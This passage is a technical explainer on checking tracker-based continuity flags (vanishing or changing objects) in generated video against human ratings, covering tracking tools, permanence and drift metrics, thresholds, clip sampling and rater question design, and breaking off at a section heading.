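# Validating tracking-based continuity flags against human judgments of video errors

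## What continuity flags are and how they are checked against people

Video generators make video from a text prompt, a still image or earlier video. Their output can look photographic even when an object vanishes, appears from nowhere or turns into something else, which never happens in unedited camera footage. A continuity flag is an automated mark at a point in a video where one of these errors seems to occur. The flags usually come from a tracker, which is software that follows an object, a region or a set of points from frame to frame. Validating the flags means comparing them with what people report after watching the same videos.

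An eight-second clip of 192 frames might show a woman walking from left to right with a red cup in her hand, passing behind a pillar and coming out without the cup. The pillar hides her from frame 70 to frame 110. A tracker following the woman and the cup returns an outline of each for every frame, under a fixed label (1 for the woman, 2 for the cup). Both outlines are empty while she is behind the pillar. The woman's outline returns at frame 111, but the cup's stays empty to the end of the clip. A simple rule then flags the cup because it was last seen in frame 69 and is still missing after the woman reappears in frame 111.

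Suppose a woman in a video carries a cup behind a pillar and comes out without it. One viewer might report that the cup disappeared. Another might assume she put it down behind the pillar and see nothing wrong. A third might be watching her face and never notice the cup. The second interpretation is harder to maintain if her fingers are still curled around a missing handle, but the tracker's record for the cup is the same either way. Whether the flag counts as correct therefore depends on the reference label, which is the human judgment (usually combined from several raters) used to score the flag.

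The cup example is invented, but failures like it are common. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that vanish behind an obstacle and reappear in impossible positions as a characteristic fault of current generators.

### How software follows a cup

Object detection finds things in a single frame and draws a box or an outline round each. It does not link objects across frames, so if a detector finds a red cup in both frame 69 and frame 111, its output does not show whether they are the same cup. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a system from Meta, therefore pairs a detector with a tracker. The user types a short phrase such as "red cup". In each frame, the detector looks for everything that fits the phrase, the tracker carries the existing outlines forward from the frame before, and a matching step pairs detections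 with those outlines by how much they overlap. A detection that matches no existing outline gets a new label.

The outlines are segmentation masks. A mask is the set of pixels that belong to one object in one frame, and a chain of masks through the video is a mask track. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can extend a mask through the rest of the clip from a single click on the cup in one frame. Because an object can be absent from some frames, the system also outputs a score for how likely the object is to be visible in the current frame. A "vanished" flag is based on an empty mask or a low visibility score.

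Point tracking works on a finer scale. *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (2026) defines the task as finding the same physical spot on a surface in every frame, such as a chip on the cup's rim, or reporting it as hidden when something covers it, when it leaves the picture or when the surface turns away. For each point and frame, a point tracker can return a position, a visibility value and a confidence value, as in *Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (2025). The confidence value is the tracker's estimate of how far off the position may be.

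Good point data distinguish objects that are hidden from objects that are gone. *WorldRover* (2026), which produces computer-rendered videos with known geometry, records the position of every point in every frame and stores visibility separately, so a track continues when an object passes behind a pillar. A generated clip has no such geometry. If a cup is hidden during frames 70 to 110, its true position in those frames is not recorded, so a flag has to rely on the frames before and after.

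Software can also check continuity with appearance embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe how a face or an object looks. Two pictures of the same cup should give similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. *VideoMemory* (2026) applies this to videos made of several shots. For people, it crops the faces from the middle frame of each shot and compares their embeddings with those from the first shot. For props, it first uses a text description to locate the object. The result is a continuity score for how well identity holds over the video, and somebody must set a threshold to turn that score into a flag.

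### Permanence errors and identity errors

The missing cup is a permanence error. Object permanence means that an object continues to exist unless something in the scene explains its absence. *World Consistency Score* (Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues, 2025) names the two ordinary explanations, that the object left the frame or that another object covers it, and proposes penalizing neither. The proposal has no test results, but any permanence flag needs this exemption. Without it, the cup would trigger a flag at frame 70, when it goes behind the pillar, and so would the woman.

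Suppose instead that she comes out holding a blue mug. This is an identity error, because she is holding something but it is the wrong object. Identity errors can be sudden, as here, or gradual. In identity drift, a person's or object's appearance changes gradually until it no longer looks like the same one. *RECAP-Forcing* (2026) measured drift by comparing every frame of a five-minute video with the first. Similarity fell to 0.61 for a baseline generator, while the paper's own method was at 0.81 after one minute and stayed there. These figures describe whole frames, so a changed background can lower them too, and a threshold on them would flag some videos in which the person has not changed. In a separate one-minute test, the paper also measured the subject alone, cut out of the frame, and its advantage over the baseline was about half as large (0.05 against 0.11).

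Identity checks also have to allow for legitimate changes in appearance, such as when a character takes off her coat or gets soaked in the rain. *A$^2$RD* (2026), a method for generating long videos, handles this with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers questions about them. It prompts the VLM to list the differences between a character's earlier and current appearance, sort them into those the story justifies and those it leaves unexplained, and mark a violation only for clear cases such as a different face or body type. Dirt on the outfit and changes of lighting do not count. These criteria are a judgment call, and a rater without the same instructions may well decide differently.

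In a single clip, the two types of error need different detectors. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) counts an object as preserved in a frame only if SAM 2 returns a mask for it and a VLM recognises it. The paper gives cases where one check fails and the other is right. When a tree had disappeared, the tracker correctly lost it, but the VLM mistook other trees nearby for the missing one. In two other cases, the tracker kept following a blob that no longer looked like the object, and the VLM rejected it. Across the 12 systems tested, though, the scores for permanence and appearance had a correlation of 0.93. Merging them may therefore lose little when the aim is only to find the better generator, but a merged score would not show what went wrong in the cup clip.

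### When the error is the tracker's

The same flag can appear on a clip with no error. If the woman comes out with the same red cup but the tracker fails to pick it up again, the record is identical to the first one, with label 2 empty from frame 70 to the end. The record therefore doesn't show whether the generator or the tracker lost the cup.

This happens under the same conditions in which permanence errors arise. Ravi and colleagues report that SAM 2 can lose or confuse objects in crowded scenes, after long occlusions (stretches in which something blocks the view) and in long videos, and that it struggles with thin, fast-moving details and with nearby objects that look alike. *SAM2Long* (2024) adds that errors accumulate once SAM 2 has lost the object or started to follow the wrong one after an occlusion.

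Some false disappearances come from a single line of code. *3D Point Tracking with State Space Models* (2026) examines a hand-written visibility rule under which one failed check marks a point as hidden in every later frame. In the paper's three test sets, between 52 and 66 percent of the points reappear after an occlusion, but the rule never marks them as visible again. A continuity flag built on that output would wrongly mark objects as vanished when they had only passed behind something.

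Trackers can also make identity switches, passing one object's label to another, which can hide a real error or create a false flag. If a second red cup stands on a table beyond the pillar, the tracker may move label 2 to it, and the real disappearance then goes unflagged. A tracker may also give an old object a new label. If the woman's cup does come back but the matching step fails, the record shows one cup vanishing and another appearing from nowhere, which could produce two flags in a clip with no error. He et al. encountered this problem when they used SAM 3 on real 360-degree recordings stored as flat pictures. An object that crossed the right-hand edge came back in at the left, often under a new label, even though it had moved continuously. To address this, they placed a second copy of the video beside the first so that the object's path no longer broke at the edge.

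Rakheja and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings of the object across frames to catch such mix-ups. This helps when the two objects look different, but much less when they look alike, such as two red cups of the same make.

### The four outcomes

For any stretch of video there is either a flag or none, and the reference label either contains an error or does not. That gives four possible outcomes, here with versions of the cup clip:

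| | The reference label contains an error | The reference label contains no error |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Correct flag: the cup is gone and the software marks it | False alarm: the cup came back but the tracker lost it |
| **No flag** | Missed error: the cup is gone but its label moved to a cup on the table | Correct silence: the cup came back and the tracker kept it |

Precision and recall summarise the table. Precision is the share of flags that match an error in the reference labels, and recall is the share of labelled errors that the software flagged. If the software raises ten flags on a film in which people found eight errors, and six of the flags each match a different error, precision is six in ten and recall is six in eight. Both measures leave out the moments when the software correctly raised no flag. This is by design, because most of any film has no errors, and software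 that never raised a flag would be right nearly everywhere.

### What the flag is for

Which mistake matters more depends on what someone does with the flag.

Flags can direct a reviewer to the suspect moments in a long video. A false alarm takes only a few seconds to check, but a missed error is worse because the reviewer has no reason to visit that moment. It therefore makes sense to accept modest precision in return for high recall, though if flags appear every few seconds, the reviewer might as well watch the whole video. Carion and colleagues used similar triage to collect training data for SAM 3, steering human annotators towards crowded clips and clips where tracking had failed. However, they were looking for tracker errors, and those same clips are false alarms for someone checking a video generator.

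A flag can also act as a gate, where every unflagged video goes out without review. Missed errors then reach the audience, while false alarms mean discarding or remaking good clips, which may take little effort. The key measure is the share of accepted videos that still contain an error, which depends on the base rate, the share of all videos that contain one. If one clip in fifty is faulty, a gate that accepts everything still delivers 98 percent clean clips, even though it catches no errors and so has a recall of zero.

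When generators are ranked by averages over many videos, a tracker's mistakes do little harm to the order as long as they affect all generators equally. He et al. report that their rankings mostly stayed the same when they swapped individual scoring components, which is reassuring about the ranking but is little evidence about any one clip. Mistakes that affect some generators more than others can distort the ranking. For example, a generator that tends to produce crowds and thin, fast objects will get more false alarms than one that tends to produce empty rooms.

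A generator can also score well if its videos leave out the difficult events in the prompt. If the woman stays in front of the pillar when the prompt sends her behind it, the cup is never hidden and its consistency is not tested. To account for this, *MBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first uses a VLM to check whether the demanding event, such as an occlusion, took place. It scores consistency only on the videos that pass this check, then combines that score with the share of videos that passed, so leaving out the event lowers the final score.

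### People as the standard

All of this treats human judgment as the standard, which is the usual practice. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had 20 raters compare pairs of generated videos without knowing which system had made each one. They rejected VLMs as judges because earlier studies had found them weak in the abilities being tested, including basic knowledge of how objects behave. *Identity-Consistent Video Generation under Large Facial-Angle Variations* (2026) likewise calls human evaluation the most reliable approach, but for judging how natural a moving face looks, which is vaguer than whether a cup is there.

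Human judges are still fallible. They look elsewhere, supply explanations that the video never showed, and interpret the same instruction differently. Even for the simpler task of outlining whatever a phrase refers to, Carion and colleagues collected test labels from three experts and allowed more than one valid interpretation. In the cup example, if the reference label comes from a viewer who missed the error while watching the woman's face, a correct flag counts as a false alarm, and the rater's mistake lowers the software's measured precision.

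## Turning object tracks into a flag that can be tested

The rule behind a flag has to be exact enough that two people running it on the same clip get the same flags before those flags can be compared with what viewers report. To make a rule like "the cup is still missing after the woman reappears" that exact, someone has to decide which objects the software follows, what counts as finding one in a frame, how different an object may look before it counts as another object, and which absences are not errors. The published scores for generated video differ on these decisions, and each has some errors it cannot detect as a result.

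### Choosing the objects and starting the tracks

Software cannot flag an object it never tracked, so the list of tracked objects limits recall. Rakheja and colleagues suggest running a detector on the first frame and tracking whatever it finds. That works for the cup clip, where the woman and the cup are both visible from frame 1. But it would miss a hat that disappears at frame 150 if the man wearing it only walked in at frame 90.

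DynSC-Eval, the scoring system in *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), instead looks for new subjects throughout the video and starts a track for each one. It comes from a different team than MBench. Every extra track gives the tracker another chance to fail, so false alarms are likely to rise with recall.

At the other extreme, a flag can cover only a fixed list of objects. In *WMEval*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) test interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's controls, against the same scene in the Unity game engine. They built the scenes, so they know what should be there. In a garden scene, they track five landmarks: a tree, two lamp posts and two rockery ornaments. An object outside the list, such as a bench that appears from nowhere, cannot raise a flag.

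For a clip made from a text prompt, the prompt can supply the list of objects to track. "A woman carries a red cup behind a pillar" gives the woman, the cup and the pillar. The pillar belongs on the list even if nobody expects it to vanish, because the software needs its outline to determine why the cup is out of sight. If the generator never drew a cup, it failed to follow the prompt, but no object has vanished. An object should therefore have to be visible for some minimum time, say 12 frames, before it can count as lost.

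Throwing out tracks that look unreliable would delete the evidence of errors in generated video, since a cup that melts away also changes size abruptly. *AdSpark* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and benchmark for product advertisements, uses this kind of filter when collecting real footage. It drops frames in which the product is very small, its mask changes size abruptly, its centre jumps or the mask touches the edge of the picture. This is reasonable for gathering clean training clips.

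DynSC-Eval uses a narrower filter. When a track begins or ends partway through a video, Zhang and colleagues leave its first or last four frames out of the appearance comparison, because a half-visible object gives a misleading embedding. They still use the neighbouring frames to decide whether the object appeared or vanished suddenly.

Dropping whole clips is riskier because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the clips a tracker cannot follow come disproportionately from the weakest generators. Leaving them out makes those generators look better than they are. For their permanence score, they keep a missing landmark in the denominator, and a video that loses all five scores zero. A validation should likewise keep clips in the count when the tracker fails, and record their outcomes.

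### Is the cup in this frame?

Rakheja and colleagues define object permanence as the share of frames in which an object is visible, counted from its first appearance and averaged over all objects:

$$\text{OP} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{a_1}{b_1}+\frac{a_2}{b_2}+\dots+\frac{a_N}{b_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects. For the first object, $a_1$ is the number of frames in which the tracker finds it, and $b_1$ is the number of frames from its first appearance to the end of the video. The other fractions are defined in the same way for the other objects.

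In the cup clip, the pillar hides the cup for 41 of the 192 frames. If the cup comes back and stays, the tracker finds it in 151 frames and it scores 79 percent. If the woman instead walks in front of the pillar and the cup vanishes from her hand for 12 frames (half a second), it is visible in 180 frames and scores 94 percent, so the faulty clip scores higher than the good one. The score therefore has to exclude hidden frames. With the 41 hidden frames removed from the denominator, the good clip scores 100 percent, and the clip in which the cup never returns scores 69 out of 151, or 46 percent.

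The same proposal contains a simpler ratio, which counts the object as present in every frame between its first and last sighting. A disappearance therefore doesn't lower the score if the object later returns. The blinking cup scores 100 percent because it is there in the last frame.

Neither version catches an object that appears from nowhere, because the count starts only once the object is there, but Rakheja and colleagues list sudden appearances among the errors they want to penalise. In the clip where the cup never returns, the woman scores 100 percent and the cup 46, for an average of 73. If a mug also appears on the floor at frame 150 and stays, the mug scores 100 percent, so this second error raises the average to 82.

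For their five landmarks, Hu and colleagues use a detector in each frame:

$$\text{ObjPerm} = \frac{D}{L\times T}\times 100\%$$

$L$ is the number of landmarks, $T$ is the number of frames, and $D$ is the number of detections. Each landmark adds 1 to $D$ for every frame in which the detector's confidence that it is there reaches a set threshold. The score can register a lamp post that disappears and doesn't return, but not one lamp post turning into another, because the detector will recognize any convincing lamp post. The formula also does not account for the camera's position. In these tests the camera swings by 45 degrees or turns a full circle, and any frame in which it has turned away from a landmark counts as a loss unless someone removes that frame first.

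PersistBench, the benchmark by He and colleagues, adds the VLM check described earlier:

$$\text{Perm} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\text{SAM}_t \wedge \text{VLM}_t]$$

$\text{SAM}_t$ and $\text{VLM}_t$ are the two results for frame $t$, and the bracket equals 1 only when both components detect the object. Either component can therefore cause a false absence. If SAM 2 wrongly loses a cup in 2 percent of frames and the VLM wrongly rejects it in 3 percent, the combined check can miss the cup in up to 5 percent of frames.

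All these scores discard the order of the frames. A permanence score of 50 percent could mean that the cup vanished halfway through the video or that it was missing from every other frame, and a viewer would describe these errors very differently. A flag that has to show when an error occurs needs the frame-by-frame record behind the average.

### Is it still the same cup?

Presence alone would pass a woman who comes out from behind the pillar with a different face. In MBench, Zhang and colleagues check faces by sampling 32 frames evenly from the video and detecting every face in them. ArcFace, a face-recognition model, turns each face into an embedding. The software compares a new face with each existing track's latest embedding and with its running average, and adds the face to a track if the cosine similarity is at least 0.15. Otherwise it starts a new track. The final score measures how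 close each face is to the mean of its own track:

$$\text{Identity} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\cos(\phi_{k,i},\bar{\phi}_k)$$

$K$ is the number of tracks, $N_k$ is the number of faces in track $k$, $\phi_{k,i}$ is one face's embedding and $\bar{\phi}_k$ is the track's mean embedding. Slow drift, which a comparison of neighbouring frames could easily miss, lowers this score. Short failures can occur between the sampled frames and be missed. In the eight-second cup clip the software would sample every sixth frame, but in MBench's 25-second videos the samples are about 0.8 seconds apart.

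The matching step can also give a larger change a better score. Suppose the woman's face changes completely halfway through the clip, and each of the two faces is perfectly steady. If their similarity is 0.30, both faces go into one track and the score is 0.81. If their similarity is 0.10, which is below the matching threshold, the second face starts its own track. Each track is perfectly consistent, so the score is 1. A flag built on these tracks needs an extra rule for when one face track stops in the middle of a scene and another starts in the same place.

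DynSC-Eval measures change from a fixed starting point. Zhang and colleagues crop each subject out of every frame and compute its embedding with DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. They average the first four embeddings of a track into a reference $r$ and the last four into an endpoint $e$. With all lists scaled to length 1, and $f_t$ as the embedding in frame $t$, the three drift scores for one track are:

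$$\text{Endpoint drift} = 1 - r\cdot e$$

$$\text{Mean reference drift} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{V}}(1 - r\cdot f_t)$$

$$\text{Worst-frame drift} = \max_{t\in\mathcal{V}}(1 - r\cdot f_t)$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the set of frames with a usable view of the subject. The product $r\cdot f_t$ is the cosine similarity, so each score is 0 for an unchanged object and grows as the object changes.

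The table gives invented values for a cup that stays in full view for 192 frames. Its distance from the reference is about 0.05 while it looks like itself and 0.60 when it looks like a blue mug.

| What happens | Endpoint drift | Mean reference drift | Worst-frame drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup becomes a mug for 12 frames, then a cup again | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| The cup turns into a mug slowly and evenly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
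| The cup never changes, but blur spoils one frame | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The mug's half-second error barely changes the mean, because only 12 of the 192 frames are bad, and the endpoint score does not detect it. Worst-frame drift detects the error with a score of 0.60, but a single blurred frame with nothing wrong in it gets the same score. Requiring the distance to stay high for several frames in a row would distinguish the error from the blur.

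DynSC-Eval averages the worst-frame scores over all subjects in the evaluation, which can hide a high score for one object. If one of 20 objects reaches 0.60 and the rest stay at 0.05, the average is only 0.08. This may be acceptable for ranking generators, but a flag should use each track's own score.

To test which scores respond to which errors, Zhang and colleagues drew 30-second videos of 20 moving shapes and altered some of the shapes. In one condition, the altered shapes vanished, appeared suddenly or turned into a star for eight frames. With half the shapes altered, average endpoint drift rose only from 0.096 to 0.107, while the share of tracks with at least one detected sudden event rose from 0 to exactly 0.5, matching the share of shapes altered. When the shapes instead changed slowly and permanently, such as a circle becoming a triangle, endpoint drift rose to 0.250 while the share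 of tracks with a sudden event stayed below 0.02. Flags for brief breaks and for slow drift therefore need separate measurements. The perfect detection of sudden events is limited evidence of how well the method works on real video, because drawn shapes are far easier to follow than a cup in a moving hand and the injected errors closely match the definitions that the software checks.

In PersistBench, He and colleagues average appearance similarity over only the frames in which SAM 2 produced a mask, so that the result does not depend on how long the object lasts. A cup that looks perfect for 69 frames and then vanishes still gets a perfect appearance score. For main characters, Hu and colleagues instead measure the share of frames in which detection confidence, mask quality and similarity to the first frame each reach a threshold. This score captures both disappearance and change, but a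 failed frame could mean either one, or just a poor mask.

### Absences that have an explanation

A track may end simply because the object left the picture. Rakheja and colleagues propose checking the object's last few positions and assuming a normal exit if it was moving towards the edge. DynSC-Eval counts a sudden appearance or disappearance only if the track begins or ends away from the edges of the picture and away from the start and end of the video, and if the same region of the neighbouring frame contains no compatible object. Both rules also excuse some real errors, such as a cup that moves towards the edge and dissolves just before reaching it. Excusing a wider strip along the edges removes more false alarms but hides more real errors, so the written rule should state the strip's width.

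Occlusion is harder because it happens in the middle of the picture. Rakheja and colleagues would not flag an object as missing when another object's mask covers it entirely. That works only if the software has a mask for the object in front, which is why the pillar had to be on the list. DynSC-Eval's published rule for sudden disappearance mentions edges and compatible objects but has no separate exemption for occlusion. If the tracker detects the cup again on the far side, the track continues and no event occurs. If the woman stops behind the pillar and stays there, her track ends in the middle of the picture, and the rule as worded would count her as vanished.

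An excuse for a missing object also has to expire once the object should be visible again. The pillar explains the cup's absence only from frame 70 to frame 110, because the woman is back in full view at frame 111. Trackers often need a moment to recover an object, so the rule might allow another 12 frames and decide at frame 122. This gives three possible times for the error: the last sighting at frame 69, the end of the excuse at frame 111 and the decision at frame 122. Frame 111 is probably closest to what a viewer would mark, because the empty hand comes into view then.

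By controlling the camera, test designers can sometimes avoid having to judge whether an object has a valid reason to be missing. He and colleagues crop ordinary views out of 360-degree recordings and choose a camera path that keeps the object in frame throughout. They then ask the generator for that same view, so the object should never be absent. For world models that accept camera commands, Zhang and colleagues, in MBench, move the camera until the target is out of view, hold the camera still, and bring it back along the same path. Someone who has only finished clips can do neither and must work out from the pixels whether an absence is justified.

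Deliberate cuts break most of these rules. When an advertisement cuts from a bottle on a table to a woman's face, the bottle's mask becomes empty in one frame, even though the bottle was far from any edge and nothing was in front of it. A flag that doesn't account for cuts would fire at every edit. Zhang, Zhu and Chen wrote prompts that ask for a single continuous shot, so their evaluation avoids this problem.

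In AdSpark, Yang and colleagues first divide the video into shots using TransNetV2, a program that detects cuts, and match these to the shots in the advertisement's plan by how much they overlap in time. Within each shot, they track the product with a detector and SAM 2, and measure how far the mask's centre moves, how much its area varies and how well neighbouring masks overlap. Across a cut, a bottle may change position or fill the picture in a close-up, but its label should stay the same. They therefore compare only the product's appearance across cuts, using DINOv3 embeddings from just before and just after each one.

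This makes the cut detector part of the flag. If it misses a cut, every object in the old shot seems to vanish. It can also mistake a generator's glitch for a cut, and the flag then misses a real error. A shot plan helps here because a detected cut that isn't in the plan may be a glitch.

AdSpark's results also show how a cross-cut score can mislead. A generator called VACE scored 71 out of 100 for the product's resemblance to the reference image, the second-best of 19 systems, but only 2 for consistency across cuts and near zero for the naturalness of transitions. Most likely, VACE rarely produced the planned cuts and got no credit for them. In that case, a flag that treated the 2 as evidence that the product changed would be wrong, so the flag needs a separate outcome for videos with no cut to compare.

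### Setting the threshold

A share of frames makes a poor threshold because it depends on the length of the video. The cup that disappears for half a second scores 94 percent in the eight-second clip, but the same disappearance in a one-minute video of 1,440 frames scores 99 percent. A rule that flags anything under 95 percent would catch the error in the short video and miss it in the long one, although viewers see the same error in both. Counting consecutive frames of unexplained absence avoids this problem. The next table applies such a rule, with a limit of 12 frames, to invented versions of the cup clip.

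| Version | Share of frames present, hidden frames excused | Longest unexplained absence | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup comes back with the woman | 100% | 0 frames | None |
| The cup comes back, but the tracker needs 6 frames to find it | 96% | 6 frames | None |
| The woman passes in front of the pillar and the cup blinks out | 94% | 12 frames | Vanished |
| The cup never comes back | 46% | 82 frames | Vanished |

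The slow tracker and the blinking cup differ by only two percentage points in the share of frames, but one gap is twice as long as the other. The 12-frame limit still misses an 11-frame disappearance, which some viewers would notice.

Appearance needs its own threshold. Zhang and colleagues average the embeddings in pairs of frames and flag a sudden change when the distance between neighbouring pairs exceeds 0.35, which they describe as a conservative value for large and visible changes. They lower it to 0.16 for driving videos because, they say, driving demands stricter consistency. The first threshold is more than twice the second, and the distance calculation cannot determine where viewers start to notice a change. Both values also apply only to one embedding model and one way of smoothing. A distance of 0.35 between two DINOv3 embeddings has no fixed equivalent in ArcFace, and MBench's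 threshold of 0.15 is for assigning faces to tracks, so it should not be used as a limit for identity errors.

A practical way to choose the threshold is to label a small set of pilot clips, try several values on them and pick one that suits the flag's purpose. A flag that helps reviewers can trigger more easily than one that discards clips. The threshold then stays fixed and the validation uses new clips, because measuring precision and recall on the clips used for tuning makes both look better than they are. Saving the underlying numbers (gap lengths, distances, detection confidences) with each flag also lets someone with a different purpose change the threshold without running the tracker again.

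### Running the flag on real footage first

Running the finished flag on real, unedited video takes little effort and should come before any human study. Real objects do not vanish, so almost every flag will be a false alarm. PersistBench could supply this footage, since He and colleagues have a real reference video for each generated one.

A flag can fire on many real clips even when the software finds the object in almost every frame. Suppose it finds the object in 99.6 percent of real frames. A clip of 192 frames then has about 0.8 failed frames on average. If those failures fell at random, about half of all clips would contain at least one, so a flag that fired on a single missing frame would be useless. A flag that required 12 missing frames in a row would almost never fire. But if the failures come in long runs, the 12-frame flag would also fire on some real clips, and the frame average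 would not show this. This control should therefore report the share of real clips that the flag marks.

The control also needs enough clips. If none of 100 real clips raises a flag, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, if one generated clip in fifty is faulty, false alarms would outnumber faulty clips.

This kind of control can show that a measurement is unreliable. Hu and colleagues scored the game engine's own video against the engine's record of where everything was. The video was correct by definition, but the estimated depth of objects in the garden scene was off by as much as 222 percent. The generators' errors in that scene ranged from 33 to 170 percent. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the depth differences between generators in that scene as qualitative only.

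A flag can pass the control and still have low recall. Software that reported every object as present in every frame would score 100 percent on real footage but miss every disappearance. Planted errors can partly test recall. For example, an editor can paint the cup out of a real clip for 12 frames and check whether the flag detects its absence. The drawn shapes in DynSC-Eval serve the same purpose in a simpler setting. However, painted-out cups are cleaner than the errors generators make, since a generated cup may smear into the sleeve over 20 frames and never be plainly gone.

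A control that used PersistBench's reference views as its real footage would not test whether the flag handles someone leaving and coming back, because those views keep the object in the frame from start to finish. It would also cover only objects that software could already follow, because He and colleagues used SAM 3 to track the objects in order to aim the virtual camera. Real footage for the cup flag should include people carrying things behind pillars, and it should have the same length and resolution as the generated clips.

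Most importantly, a tracker that works on real video may not work on generated video. Hu and colleagues found this with a half-filled bottle. In the game engine's video, the tracker's mask matched the inside of the bottle almost perfectly (an overlap of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match), although only about half of the masked area was liquid. In the generated versions, the masked area ranged from about half to 16 times the area in the matching engine video. They then kept only clips in which the mask was never empty and its area was between half and twice the reference area, which excluded 15 of 40 generated clips.

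## Choosing the videos and collecting human judgments

Once the flag has a written rule and a fixed threshold, the next step is to choose clips to run it on and have people watch them. The choice of clips limits which errors can appear, and the question raters are asked determines which of those errors the reference labels include.

### Which clips to label

Raters should judge a random sample of the unflagged clips as well as the flagged ones. Judging only flagged clips takes less work, but it measures precision and leaves recall unknown. Suppose the flag marks 60 of 1,000 clips and raters confirm an error in 45 of them, for a precision of 75 percent. If 5 of the other 940 clips contain an error, recall is 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. If 135 of them do, recall is 45 out of 180, or 25 percent. Researchers should record what share of the flagged clips and what share of the unflagged clips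 they sample, because the recall estimate depends on both.

Random sampling is slow when errors are rare. If one clip in fifty is faulty, 500 random clips contain about ten faulty ones, which is too few to estimate recall precisely. Prompts that ask for difficult events produce faulty clips more often. In the object-permanence benchmark by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 90 of the 150 scene templates hide an object, and the key event always falls in the part of the video that the generator has to produce. *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) instead takes 5,452 prompts from a collection that ordinary users had typed into a video generator. This sample is closer to everyday output, but probably few of its prompts call for an object to be hidden. A validation can use both kinds of prompt if it reports the results separately, since only the everyday prompts give a realistic base rate.

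A collection of known failures can't replace such a sample. *BrokenVideos* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,254 generated videos, all with a visible fault. If a flag counts as correct whenever the clip has some fault, no flag on these videos can be a false alarm. The validation set has 150 normal videos and 150 broken ones, but precision measured on an even mix would be far too high for a service where one clip in fifty is faulty.

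The clips should come from the generators that the flag will have to check, because consistency varies widely between generators. *MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes VidMotion, a dataset of 1,166 real videos and 5,713 videos from nine generators. On its hardest prompts, the average human score for object consistency ranged from 1.3 out of 5 for LongCat-Video to 3.8 for Seedance 2.0. A sample made up mostly of one generator's clips therefore mainly reflects that generator's base rate of errors. Including many generators adds variety but can leave too few clips from each to report recall separately. This is true of the DAVID-X dataset, described in *DAVID-XR1* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2025), which has 416 clips from 15 generators, with between 13 and 36 from each.

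Zhan and colleagues also removed videos that had degenerated badly or were otherwise unusable. Nine generated videos and one real video for each of the 166 hardest prompts would make 1,660, but the test set has 1,386. If every generator attempted every prompt, about one video in six is missing. The removed videos may be the ones with the most continuity errors, so researchers validating a continuity flag should record which videos they drop and why.

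Clip length also changes the base rate. If errors occur at random about once every 40 seconds of video, 18 percent of eight-second clips and 78 percent of one-minute clips contain at least one. Short clips also leave little time for the events that cause trouble. The videos in GeneVA last 3.2 seconds on average, and the cup in the example spends 1.7 seconds behind the pillar.

The sample should also include real videos, to check the raters. Zhan and colleagues had raters score real videos by the same procedure as the generated ones, and on the hardest prompts the real ones averaged 4.74 out of 5 for object consistency. Raters therefore find fault even with real footage, and a study can't estimate how often they do without including some. Real clips also keep raters from assuming that every clip has something wrong with it. This works best when the real clips resemble the generated ones. Zhan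 and colleagues wrote their prompts by captioning the real videos, so each generated clip has a real counterpart showing the same kind of event.

### What the rater records

Zhang, Yu and colleagues collected pairwise preferences. Their raters watched the first half of a scene, read the prompt, saw two continuations in random order and chose A, B or "about the same". They had to weigh fit to the prompt, natural motion and object permanence together. Object permanence covered objects that vanish, appear, pass through barriers or change colour, shape or number.

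A rater's preference between two continuations cannot serve as a reference label for a flag. If the cup wrongly disappears in both, the rater may still prefer A because the woman walks more naturally in it. The study's 361 comparisons between different systems are enough to roughly rank 14 generators, but they don't show whether any particular clip contains a permanence error.

Other forms of judgment come closer:

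| Form | An answer for the cup clip | Precision and recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | "Clip A is better than clip B" | No |
| Rating scale | "Object consistency: 2 out of 5" | Only after someone chooses the score below which a clip counts as faulty |
| Yes or no for the clip | "Yes, something vanished" | Yes, counted in clips |
| Yes or no for each object | "Yes, the cup vanished" | Yes, counted in objects |
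| Mark in time and space | "The cup is missing from frame 111, at her right hand" | Yes, counted in single errors |

Averaging ratings loses information. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 have the same mean as 4, 4 and 4, but in the first case one rater may have seen a cup vanish while the other two missed it, and in the second all three may have disliked a slight wobble. A cut-off at 4.5 would label both clips faulty, along with some real footage.

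A yes-or-no answer for the whole clip is quick to collect, but it can make a flag count as correct even when the software flagged the wrong object. For example, if a cup vanishes and the software flags a woman's hat, the flag still matches the rater's "yes" for that clip. Asking about each object prevents this, but it doesn't show whether the software flagged the same moment the rater noticed. That matters when reviewers use the flag to find the error in the clip.

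Having raters mark the time segment of each error solves that problem if the segments are narrow enough. *Spotlight* (2025) describes a dataset of 600 generated videos in which annotators marked the segment where each error occurred and explained the error. The videos last 6.5 seconds on average and the marked segments last 2.49 seconds, so a flag placed at random would land inside a typical segment more than a third of the time. Asking raters for the first frame in which they can tell something is wrong gives a much stricter test.

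Lin and colleagues collected a mask of the faulty region in every frame. This suits a melting face, but a vanished cup has no pixels to outline, so an annotator would have to outline an empty hand instead. A click where the object should be is enough to match a rater's report with a flag.

Annotators made the masks in BrokenVideos with a tool based on SAM 2 and corrected the results by hand. A flag that also relies on SAM 2 could share any mistakes they missed, and that agreement would make the flag look more accurate than it is.

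### Asking about the cup or asking about anything

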